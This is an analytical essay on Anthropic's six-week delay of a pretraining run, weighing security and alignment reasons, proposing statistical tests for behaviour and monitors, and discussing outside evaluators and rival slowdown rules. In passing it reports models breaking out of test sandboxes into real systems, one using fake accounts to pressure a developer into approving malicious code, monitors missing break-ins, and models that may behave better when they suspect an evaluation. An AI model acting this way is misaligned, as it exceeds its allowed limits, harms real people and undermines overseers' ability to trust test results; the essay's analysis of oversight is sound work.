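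Some security work is also easier to do before the cluster is running anything important. Engineers can remove unneeded accounts while a model trains, but moving the run to an isolated network, replacing the software that controls access to the weights or installing hardware that limits outgoing data could interrupt training or introduce faults.

### Building safeguards during the run

Anthropic can improve security without stopping development: it began a company-wide security effort in April and still released Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in August. A reader could reasonably ask why the next round of improvements has to delay a training run when the previous one didn't delay those releases.

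One reason is that the earlier round left gaps, including the connection that let Claude reach the internet during tests. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that AI companies needed to use any extra time for "serious preventative controls, which still seem to be missing". The next model may also be a more attractive target than Fable 5, so gaps that Anthropic could tolerate in the spring may now be too dangerous.

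The case for having safeguards ready before pretraining is stronger for some safeguards than for others. Classifiers that detect misuse by customers can wait until shortly before release. Monitors for agents have to be ready when a model first gets tools. Protection against theft has to work whenever valuable weights exist, including the months when Anthropic would still be building that protection.

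### Why security is the stronger reason to wait

The two reasons differ mainly in what Anthropic can do if it starts pretraining too early. If poor pretraining data produces a badly aligned model, the company can keep the model from acting, train it further or discard it. Discarding it would be expensive, but the loss would fall mostly on Anthropic, as long as its tests caught the problem. If someone steals a checkpoint, Anthropic can't get it back, even if it improves its security later.

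Security also depends less on uncertain research than cleaning pretraining data does. Anthropic already knows that restricted clusters, fewer accounts and tighter limits on outgoing data make theft harder. The case for cleaning the data rests largely on experiments with much smaller models, and nobody knows how much of the benefit would remain after Anthropic's full post-training.

Even so, the security argument justifies delaying the run only for protections that Anthropic can finish in the extra weeks and that would be harder to add once training has begun. A restricted cluster meets both conditions, but thorough staff vetting and better chips will take years, so the run will start without them. The only alignment work that has to come before pretraining is removing harmful text from the data. Anthropic could keep fixing the flaws in its reinforcement learning environments, which are the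 likelier cause of Claude's failures in 2026, until the model reaches post-training in the spring.

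## What would count as ready in January, and who would judge it

Amodei attached one condition to the January start. Anthropic "will extend the delay" if it is not satisfied with its "safety and security progress", according to Prokerala's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. This is a weaker condition than being ready, because a company can be satisfied with six weeks of progress and still have serious gaps to close.

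Anthropic does not appear to have published a threshold or test for readiness, or said who will decide. Amodei's promise also doesn't include a maximum length for an extension or a date for reassessment. Rojas reports that the company has moved more than 100 technical employees to the work, but that number does not measure results. Only Anthropic knows whether it is satisfied, so nobody outside the company could show that it had broken this promise.

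### What Anthropic's policy requires before training

Anthropic used to have a firmer rule. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to delay development in only two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, and automated research is plausibly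 a large part of the reason.

- If Anthropic has such a model or will soon develop one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it must wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if it loses its lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it must wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

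*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 10 November, in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing, that it had crossed the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The announcement therefore concerns future models, quite possibly including the postponed one.

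Even so, the policy probably doesn't require the delay, because both situations also depend on competitors. Amodei believes the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic is unlikely to have clear evidence that no rival will soon catch up. Strong evidence that every rival has catastrophic risk under control seems even less likely. Anthropic chose to wait, as its policy allows, and can end the delay.

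The policy is clearer about who decides. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether a risk assessment is adequate and what it means for development, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the Trust have to approve a risk report only when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the risk other companies already create. The January decision would most naturally fall to Amodei, as chief executive, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, although Anthropic has not confirmed this.

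Anthropic could decide that it is ready without publishing anything. Its risk reports come out every three to six months, so the next is due by February, but they have to cover only models already in use, publicly or internally. Anthropic could still carry out and publish the assessment that Amodei's proposed law would require at the start of training, so that outsiders would know what evidence had satisfied the company.

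### Satisfactory progress or a fixed threshold

Anthropic has set itself more precise goals than this one. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in February 2026 it set a goal of becoming at least as good at defeating its own chemical and biological weapons filters as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people for finding such weaknesses. It set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and said it would judge the result in a report comparing its findings with theirs. In October it announced that it had met the goal early. Anthropic judged the result itself, but outsiders know what it says it compared and can ask to see the comparison.

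A fixed rule also makes failures visible. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days after its own three-month deadline. The breach was trivial but definite, and the company had to explain it. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months, which shows that a company can loosen a threshold it sets for itself.

Anthropic argues for flexibility because it thinks nobody yet knows which measurements matter most. It now regards fixed lists of controls for future models as too rigid and prefers to specify what a developer must be able to argue. Its experience with the threshold for automated research supports this view, since it revised the definition in April and again in July and admits that the threshold has been hard to define.

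Outsiders can also disagree with Anthropic about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR, which had seen extensive private data, thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

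So a fixed threshold still requires judgement, but it makes it harder for a company to lower its standard after seeing the results, which is a danger when every week of delay costs it money. Anthropic could keep most of the flexibility by publishing its tests and pass marks in December and explaining any departure from them in January. The tests below are suggestions for what it could publish.

### A possible test for security

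A security test needs a named attacker, because no system is safe from everyone. Anthropic recommends that models that can automate research be protected against the state agencies covered by RAND's SL4. If it applied that standard to this run, the run would not start in January, and probably not in the first half of 2027.

SL3, which covers criminal groups and insiders, is more realistic and still stricter than Anthropic's ASL-3 standard. Anthropic would also need to say which attackers it expects could still succeed.

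The company could then hire a team of outsiders to try to steal a dummy file as large as the real weights. Six weeks is too short for the months-long attack that SL3 allows for, so the team could start with what a real attacker would have spent those months obtaining, such as an employee's laptop and login, or control of one server in the training cluster. To pass, the defenders might have to stop the team before it had copied out data equal to 1 per cent of the file's size. A looser limit would be risky, because a thief who compressed the weights to a hundredth of their size could fit the whole model into that 1 per cent.

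A simulated theft is much better at exposing a weakness than at proving that none exists. One failed attempt would prove little, because a team that could succeed half the time would also fail half the time. Five independent failures would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the team's chance of success was below about 45 per cent.

Anthropic could also require that no critical security flaw remain open when the run starts. But staff under pressure to meet a deadline could rate a flaw as "high" instead of "critical", or stop looking for flaws in late December. The outside testers should therefore rate the flaws, using a definition that Anthropic publishes beforehand. For example, a flaw could count as critical if it lets one person obtain readable weights without a second person's approval.

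### A possible test for behaviour

To check behavioural control, Anthropic would have to test its latest finished models and small models trained on the cleaned data as stand-ins for the next model. It would also have to test the monitors that will watch the next model when it first gets tools.

If a model fails with probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent, the probability of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, this probability falls below 5 per cent at 2,995 trials. About 3,000 trials without a failure would therefore show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the model fails once, Anthropic would need about 4,700 trials to show the same, and if it fails twice, about 6,300.

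A model can meet the required failure rate and still fail this test. One that fails once in 10,000 trials on average is ten times better than required, but has about a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 3,000. Anthropic should decide in advance how many failures it will allow and how many trials it will run, because otherwise it could repeat the test until it got a run with no failures.

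Anthropic has enough time for a test of this size. The runs in which Claude broke into real systems each took roughly 10 to 34 hours. If Anthropic ran 100 at once, 3,000 runs of that length would take about two to six weeks, and it could probably run many more than 100 at once.

Making the trials independent is a bigger problem. A company could run 25 scenarios 120 times each and report 3,000 trials, but it would have learned mostly about those 25 scenarios. More repetitions would not reveal a weakness that appears only in other situations.

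Current models would fail by a wide margin on the kind of behaviour Anthropic has already measured. Mythos 5.2 had a failure rate of 3.1 per cent in the weakened sandbox, which would produce about 93 failures in 3,000 trials. A limit of 1 in 1,000 may be stricter than necessary for using a stray file, but it is too lenient for attacks on real companies, because a developer whose agents met a million comparable situations could still see hundreds of attacks.

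Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty about how often a model exceeds its limits. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of the UK AI Security Institute's 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In one case, the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). Nine out of 43 is 21 per cent, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be from about 11 to 35 per cent.

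To find out whether cleaner data helps, Anthropic could train two small models that differ only in their pretraining data. If cleaning cut the failure rate from 3 to 1.5 per cent, about 1,500 trials of each model would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

Monitors need a separate test, in which someone plants examples of bad behaviour and counts how many the monitor catches. If it catches all of 59 varied examples, we can be 95 per cent confident that its detection rate is above 95 per cent. Showing a rate above 99 per cent at the same confidence takes 299 examples without a miss.

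Four cases are too few to estimate a detection rate precisely. Anthropic's search for break-ins in July found three of the four cases now known, which is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from 19 to 99 per cent. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found the fourth case in transcripts the search had missed, which it came across while collecting records to share with METR.

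Multiplying a model's misbehaviour rate by its monitor's miss rate gives the rate of unnoticed misbehaviour only if the monitor is as good at catching the model's worst failures as its ordinary ones. On that assumption, if a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of tasks and a monitor catches 95 per cent of those, misbehaviour goes unnoticed in 1 task in 2,000. In the Mythos 5 break-in, the same error misled both the model and a monitor, so the real figure could be much worse.

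The last part of the test would be an outside review. Anthropic's policy already describes a suitable one for its risk reports. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the reviewers, who must have experience with misleading evaluations and no financial interest in the company. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, so a review commissioned in early December could be finished before the run starts.

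### The four possible outcomes

| Security | Behaviour | What Amodei's promise implies | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready | Ready | No reason to extend the delay | Amodei has not promised to start in January |
| Ready | Not ready | Extend the delay | Anthropic could do most of the remaining work during pretraining |
| Not ready | Ready | Extend the delay | Some protections will take years, so Anthropic has to choose which ones to wait for |
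| Not ready | Not ready | Extend the delay | Amodei has set no limit and no date for another decision |

The table assumes that Anthropic has to be satisfied with safety and security separately. Amodei's wording also allows the company to judge them together, so a big improvement in security could make up for disappointing results on alignment.

Anthropic has a reasonable argument for starting pretraining if only the security work is ready, as long as it has also finished cleaning the pretraining data. It could promise not to begin post-training until the rest of the alignment work is done. Starting would be easier to defend if Anthropic made this promise publicly, with a separate test for when that work is done, than if it just declared its progress satisfactory.

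If the behaviour work is ready but the theft protection is not, the case for waiting is stronger, because nobody can undo a theft. But the wait could become open-ended unless Anthropic says in advance which protections it considers essential.

If neither weight theft protection nor behavioural control is ready, the written promise is clearest but probably hardest to keep. Competitors would be moving ahead, and an extension of a few weeks might not be enough to solve either problem. The company could then cite "progress" as a reason to go ahead, since it will almost certainly have made some.

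### Why passing the tests might not be enough

Anthropic argued in its August risk report that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR staff reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

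Anthropic intends the model it starts training in January to be more capable, so the main reason for thinking the current risk is low will weaken as the run succeeds. If Anthropic's methods can't distinguish low risk from high risk, a good result from them won't be much evidence that the risk is low.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, without the access that embedded evaluators now have. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. The internal report included examples missing from the public version, and these made the reviewers think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Closer access therefore doesn't necessarily make outsiders more confident.

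Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that in 96 per cent of cases a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic had acknowledged in August that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed. The institute and Anthropic disagree about why newer models did better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests of the hacking incident. According to XenoSpectrum, one explanation is better training and the other is that the models knew they were being tested.

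Suspicion of this kind makes a clean record weaker evidence. Suppose a model suspects a test in 95 per cent of its trials, and Anthropic runs 3,000 trials without a failure. Only 150 of those trials show how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. A clean record in 150 trials shows a failure rate below 2 per cent, a limit 20 times higher than 1 in 1,000. The model may behave equally well whether or not it suspects a test, but the trials can't establish that.

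Anthropic could deal with part of this problem by checking records of real work, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. It could also test its auditing methods with a blind trial. An outside group would train harmful tendencies into some copies of a small model and leave others unchanged, and Anthropic's auditors would try to identify the altered copies. That would directly address METR's doubt, at least for kinds of misalignment that people know how to create on purpose.

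### Who could judge

Anthropic's own staff know the most about its systems, but their employer pays for every week of delay. At least 200 employees receive the company's unredacted risk reports, and staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy. These internal checks would be of little use here, because an employee who thought Anthropic was starting too early could not point to a rule it had broken.

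Embedded evaluators are the best outside judges available by January. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies have given it free access to their models.

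Even if Anthropic gives evaluators access, the public may not learn much. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and say whether its findings depended on it. Under the same terms, an evaluator of the January decision could announce that Anthropic was not ready, but might not be able to explain fully why and could not stop the run.

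The White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump in September, will also bring in outside auditors. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic and five other companies had agreed to hire these auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

If pretraining starts in early January, the auditors will have had only days to learn how Anthropic works and will have no common standard to apply. They could still check something narrower, such as whether Anthropic ran its tests as it described. If Anthropic extended the delay into February, the auditors could compare its controls with the new standards, but a company can meet a minimum standard without being ready for an unusually capable model.

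Amodei would eventually like a government agency to make the final decision. The agency could block a model's training or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable, and it would have to follow a defined procedure so that it could not act arbitrarily or in secret. Agencies or organisations they license would test the models. Johnson reports that Amodei suggested giving the power to call a pause to an existing federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. This would require a new law, so it can't affect the January decision.

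An agency would have to rely on the same weak evidence. Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supports giving the government this power but thinks disputed decisions are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is too immature. He still prefers disputed government decisions to letting companies weigh the risks and benefits of their own models.

Under Amodei's plan, a company would remain responsible for harm even after an agency's approval. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that companies should be liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they comply with the law, and that states should be free to regulate more strictly in most areas, and agrees with both points. Liability gives a developer a reason to keep looking for problems after passing a test, but it is a poor substitute for the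 test because courts act only after someone is harmed.

Anthropic could come closest to independent judgement by letting METR and its other evaluators check the results and publish a verdict before the January run begins. Anthropic would still make the decision, but the public would know if it went ahead against their advice.

### Rival rules for slowing down

Anthropic's delay is a small, voluntary version of the rule Amodei prefers for the whole industry, which would block training until safeguards catch up.

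Larsen and Dean (2026), of the AI Futures Project, prefer limits on computing power. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* proposes that companies use no more than 15 per cent of their computing power to make models more capable. Each company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by whether they contribute to capabilities, and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would verify. In their example of a company without a cap, capabilities research takes 64 per cent of computing power and serving customers takes 19 per cent. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration of AI research by a year. They doubt that a year would be long enough and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

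The two sides disagree mainly about whether anyone can tell when safeguards are good enough. A compute cap doesn't require that judgement, because the auditor counts hours of chip use. METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods are good evidence for the AI Futures Project's position, because if careful outsiders can't tell whether the tests would reveal a higher risk, an agency could approve a dangerous model in good faith.

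But a cap requires difficult judgements too. Larsen and Dean admit they can't define capabilities research precisely. They would count any work that makes models even slightly more capable, including filtering data. Anthropic's cleaning of its pretraining data would therefore probably fall under the cap, even though that cleaning is the alignment work that most needs to happen before the run. A cap also includes no criterion for lifting it, so someone would eventually have to decide whether the safeguards were ready.

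Larsen and Dean's logging system could be useful even to people who reject the cap. The public has only Anthropic's word that it is not pretraining its next model. Verified records of how Anthropic used its chips would confirm the delay and show whether the chips were used for safety research or to make its existing models more capable.

At OpenAI, Pachocki proposed a limit on pretraining loss that would apply until companies understood their models better. Developers measure loss constantly, so they would know when they were approaching the limit. But they would all need to measure it on the same text, because loss depends on what the model is predicting. OpenAI's figure of 0.732 on its own code, for example, can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 0.225.

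An agreed limit would apply to every company that accepted it, so a developer that stopped would not simply fall behind the others. Anthropic has no such assurance while it waits alone. But the companies would still need someone to decide when they understood their models well enough to continue, and they would face the same problems with evidence as Anthropic does in January.

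## What a six-week delay buys, and whether the stated reasons explain it

Anthropic's delay pushes back the start of one training run by six weeks. It probably postpones dangerous AI by much less, and the best available estimate is a few days. The delay looks more useful as time for safety work, although nobody outside the company can yet measure the results.

### How far it postpones dangerous capabilities

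The AI Futures Project has built a simulation of AI progress in which AI systems gradually take over the research that improves them. Lifland reports that, in this simulation, postponing the run delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland and his colleagues think the true figure is slightly higher.

The estimate assumes that research and development continue during the delay. Suppose, as an invented example, that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by two-thirds each year. A run that starts six weeks later would need about 12 per cent less computing power, so a 100-day run would finish 12 days sooner and the new model would arrive 30 days late instead of 42. Anthropic's researchers would still have the unreleased November model during those 30 days. If the new model would have made them 10 per cent faster, the six-week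 delay would lose them three days of progress.

This reasoning holds for dangers several models ahead. If the postponed model were itself the first with some dangerous ability, that ability would arrive about 30 days later in the example, unless another company developed it first. This possibility is worth taking seriously because Anthropic thinks its systems might soon automate AI research. A median of two to three days is consistent with some outcomes of this kind.

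Kaplan's post of 4 December helps explain why a single run may matter so little. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress, meaning better ways of designing and training models, has dominated recent growth in capabilities. On the same day, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, attributed a large part of the recent gains to improved algorithms, which let a model perform better with the same computing power or less, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). 机器之心 reports that McCandlish also said many of the year's Claude models used far fewer than 10^26 operations.

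Researchers can make much of this progress in experiments smaller than a frontier run, and Anthropic has not stopped those. But a better method produces a better model only when someone uses it to train one, so a company that kept postponing its large runs would eventually fall behind.

Kaplan also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so the effect of the delay depends partly on how Anthropic uses the chips it had set aside for the run. If researchers use them to test new training methods, the delay could speed up the work that contributes most to capabilities. Using them for alignment experiments or to serve customers would not have this effect.

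### Why the 14-day wait could matter more

Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for capabilities research is shorter than the pretraining delay, but it would apply to each new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such a wait would delay superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. Lifland's estimates use milestones that come before superintelligence.

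| Restraint | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay, once | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60 to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
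| 60 to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The delays are longer for later milestones because more waits have taken place by then. The two sets of estimates are consistent, but this is weak confirmation because both come from the same model and share any errors in it. Lifland stresses that the estimates for the longer wait are medians of wide distributions. They also assume, generously in his view, that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to an AI model. If a company could avoid the wait by describing an improvement as minor, the real delay would be shorter.

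Even a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by only about 120 days. Gould and Bostock explain that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The pretraining delay has little effect for a similar reason.

In his September essay, Amodei argued that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrived could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not add that much time. They estimate that a 60-day wait would add about a third of a year. By the AI Futures Project's median estimate, the six-week delay adds less than 1 per cent of a year.

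### How much safety work it makes room for

In recent months Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, where they will stay indefinitely. According to Nolan, most came from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, the last of which runs trained models. The company is now moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Parekh notes that they include several of its most senior capabilities leaders.

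One hundred people working for six weeks contribute 600 person-weeks, or about 11.5 person-years. The real figure before January is probably lower. Anthropic was still moving these employees when Amodei announced the delay, and the six weeks ending on 1 January include Thanksgiving and Christmas. People who have spent years on pretraining also need time to learn security work, and the existing security staff have to teach them. Engineers from reinforcement learning may be useful sooner, because the work includes repairing environments they already know.

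Even an accurate count of person-weeks would measure only effort. In the spring, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. If they stayed for ten weeks, they contributed about 1,500 person-weeks, two and a half times as much as the new transfers would provide in six weeks. They still missed the route by which Claude reached the internet during hacking tests. Checking that connection for a few days could have prevented more harm than months of work on less important systems.

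Most of the transferred employees' work will also come after January, since 100 people can do almost nine times as much in a year as in six weeks. Anthropic could have moved them without postponing the run. The delay ensures that their first 600 person-weeks of work come before pretraining instead of during it, and gives the existing safety staff the same extra time. Having that time before pretraining matters most for protecting the weights and cleaning the pretraining data.

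The transfers should slow capabilities research too. Lifland's estimate covers only the pretraining pause, and losing more than 100 experienced people indefinitely could hold Anthropic back more than starting one run late. The effect depends on the size of the teams they left and how much of those teams' work Claude can take over.

A delay can therefore be useful even if it hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives. Amodei says the purpose is to have better safeguards in place when this run begins. Even if AI progress elsewhere doesn't slow down, Anthropic could use the extra six weeks to reduce the number of people with access to the training cluster and close a route out of it.

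### Is six weeks too little?

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). According to Parekh, his reason is that American companies usually lead each other by a few months at most, and seldom lead China by more than six to twelve months. A company with a three-month lead would lose almost half of it in a six-week delay, though research during the delay would recover some of the loss.

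This is consistent with the estimate of two to three days. Amodei is comparing the delay with Anthropic's lead over its competitors, while the AI Futures Project is estimating when dangerous capabilities will arrive. The delay could set Anthropic back considerably while barely postponing those capabilities.

Lifland welcomes Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction but disagrees about the scale of the problem. The AI Futures Project does not believe researchers are a year or two away from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI helping them. It thinks making the risk very small requires many years of slower development. Because the US lead over China is much shorter than that, the group wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the negotiations failed and China seemed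 determined to race, the group would want development to resume as slowly as possible without losing the race.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, criticizes the 14-day wait but does not discuss the pretraining delay. He assumes that six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI from taking control, and that no progress happens during the waits. The waits then add 6 × 14 = 84 days. He calls these assumptions optimistic, and Gould and Bostock's figure of 37 days suggests that he is right, although they use a different end point.

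Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. He now thinks 85 is a fairer figure for Amodei's proposal, and that the driver should stop. He also objects on moral grounds. Amodei wants a law imposing waits of 60 to 90 days but won't adopt them alone, while Häggström believes that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. The pretraining delay is closer to what Häggström asks for than those longer waits are, because Anthropic adopted it without a guarantee that others would follow. He would still consider it far too small, since he wants the company to stop altogether.

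Mowshowitz criticises the strategy behind such gestures. Amodei wants Anthropic to lead a "Race to the Top", in which a company at the frontier shows that responsible practices are possible and competitors adopt them. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to do this, which encourages others to race too. He considers the safety standard at Anthropic's "top" still "woefully inadequate", so he does not think its example justifies encouraging the race. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place.

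These criticisms depend heavily on how hard alignment is. If Amodei is right that careful work can make the risk very small, several months of well-directed effort could matter a lot. But if the problem needs decades of research or an international agreement, even a year's delay by one company would be far from enough, let alone six weeks. The 2026 incidents cannot settle how hard alignment is, because they show that Anthropic can find and reduce particular faults in its models, but not whether the same approach would work on AI much more capable than its overseers.

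### A costly example for rivals

Amodei defends Anthropic's strategy by describing how competitors come to copy it. When candidates join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few have done this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He believes similar pressure sometimes comes from customers and the media.

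The example works better if Anthropic gives something up, because any company can announce a restraint it would have adopted anyway. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes circumstances leave it little choice. Postponing a frontier run and moving senior capabilities staff are sacrifices, though continuing smaller-scale research reduces how much Anthropic gives up.

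A delay also gives Anthropic practice at pausing. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop developing AI if it concluded that AI couldn't be built safely. That promise would be easier to believe if the company had already postponed a run, moved people to other work and dealt with customers and shareholders while it waited. Lifland makes this argument for the 14-day wait, which he thinks is useful partly as practice before a longer wait is necessary.

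It is unclear whether competitors are following Anthropic's example. A few hours after the announcement, OpenAI's leaders said they had taken a similar step, and Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) reported that OpenAI had echoed the call for guardrails. But OpenAI had already taken its step, so it cannot have been responding to an essay published that day. Its leaders may have been reacting to Amodei's September proposal, or they may have had their own reasons. In August, before either essay, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described how new safeguards were guiding the pace of the company's work. It cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that OpenAI's upcoming Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability.

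Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining losses on 22 November, and Kaplan wrote that he was sharing Anthropic's in response. Companies had rarely released such figures before. This is the kind of copying Amodei describes, but here OpenAI set the example and Anthropic followed.

So far, more companies have endorsed a slowdown than have acted on one. Parekh recalls that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX, Google DeepMind and Microsoft endorsed Amodei's September proposal within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed and officials in Washington called it a hoax. A company that endorses a slowdown in principle gives up nothing until it postpones a run or limits its research.

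### Other explanations for the delay

The delay could have benefits besides better security and alignment, and Anthropic's stated reasons would look much the same from outside if one of those benefits had also influenced the decision. Nothing on the public record proves that Anthropic had a hidden motive.

Repairing Anthropic's reputation after the break-ins and the October incidents is one such benefit. The timing fits, and the planned work addresses faults that the incidents exposed. Amodei denies that any incident prompted the decision. Even without his denial, the incidents would be weak evidence of a reputational motive, because they also gave Anthropic a sincere reason to want better alignment. A company mainly concerned with appearances would probably favour changes that outsiders can see. The stated reasons would gain support if embedded evaluators found that the transferred staff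 had done substantial work on problems unknown to the public.

Criticism from people who work on AI safety had also become unusually public. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months. Days before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe AI lab. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company over safety concerns, spoke at the protest.

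Nolan connects this criticism with Amodei's proposed waiting period, not with the pretraining delay. That distinction makes sense because only the waiting period restricts the use of AI to build better AI. If Anthropic postponed the run mainly to satisfy its critics, it chose something few of them had asked for. Records of what staff and outside researchers had requested before November would show whether that impression is right. The delay could also help Anthropic keep worried employees, but that reason would be hard to separate from alignment because those employees presumably want better alignment too.

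The share price is more measurable evidence, but it doesn't establish a motive either. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, eleven days before the announcement. Parekh, citing Reuters, writes that the price had fallen below the $83 offering price the week before and rose about 8 per cent, to $98.85, in early trading after the essay appeared. That implies a previous price of about $91.50, so the shares were already back above the offering price before investors read about the delay.

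A rise in the share price after the news shows how investors reacted, but not what Anthropic expected. Postponing a product usually lowers a company's expected revenue, so executives trying to lift the share price could not have counted on a rise. Investors may also have been responding to other parts of the essay, or to Amodei's statement that no safety or security incident prompted the decision. Internal discussions of the likely market reaction would be much better evidence of Anthropic's motive. So would the date of the decision, because a decision made before the shares fell could not have been a response to the fall.

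Amodei had argued for slowing down in September, before the listing, but Anthropic was already preparing to go public by then, so the timing doesn't rule out a commercial interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that Amodei's concern was probably genuine but thought it came second to his commercial ambitions, because Amodei was not worried enough to delay the listing.

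Influencing legislation is the best-documented additional purpose, because Amodei states it openly. The essay introduces Anthropic's voluntary actions as "a demonstration of our belief in these principles", meaning the five principles he wants Congress to adopt. A company can show that a proposed law is workable by following part of it before it passes. This purpose is compatible with the two stated reasons, and the word "primarily" in Amodei's paragraph on the delay leaves room for it.

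Karpf gives a less favourable account of Amodei's political aims. He argued that all the proposals in the September essay benefited Anthropic, partly by requiring competitors to adopt tests the company already used, and that Anthropic would revise them if they hindered it. The pretraining delay is some evidence against the second claim, because it does hinder Anthropic. A stronger test would come if Congress rejected Amodei's plan and competitors kept training. If Anthropic then dropped its restraints while its safeguards were still lacking, Karpf's account would look more convincing.

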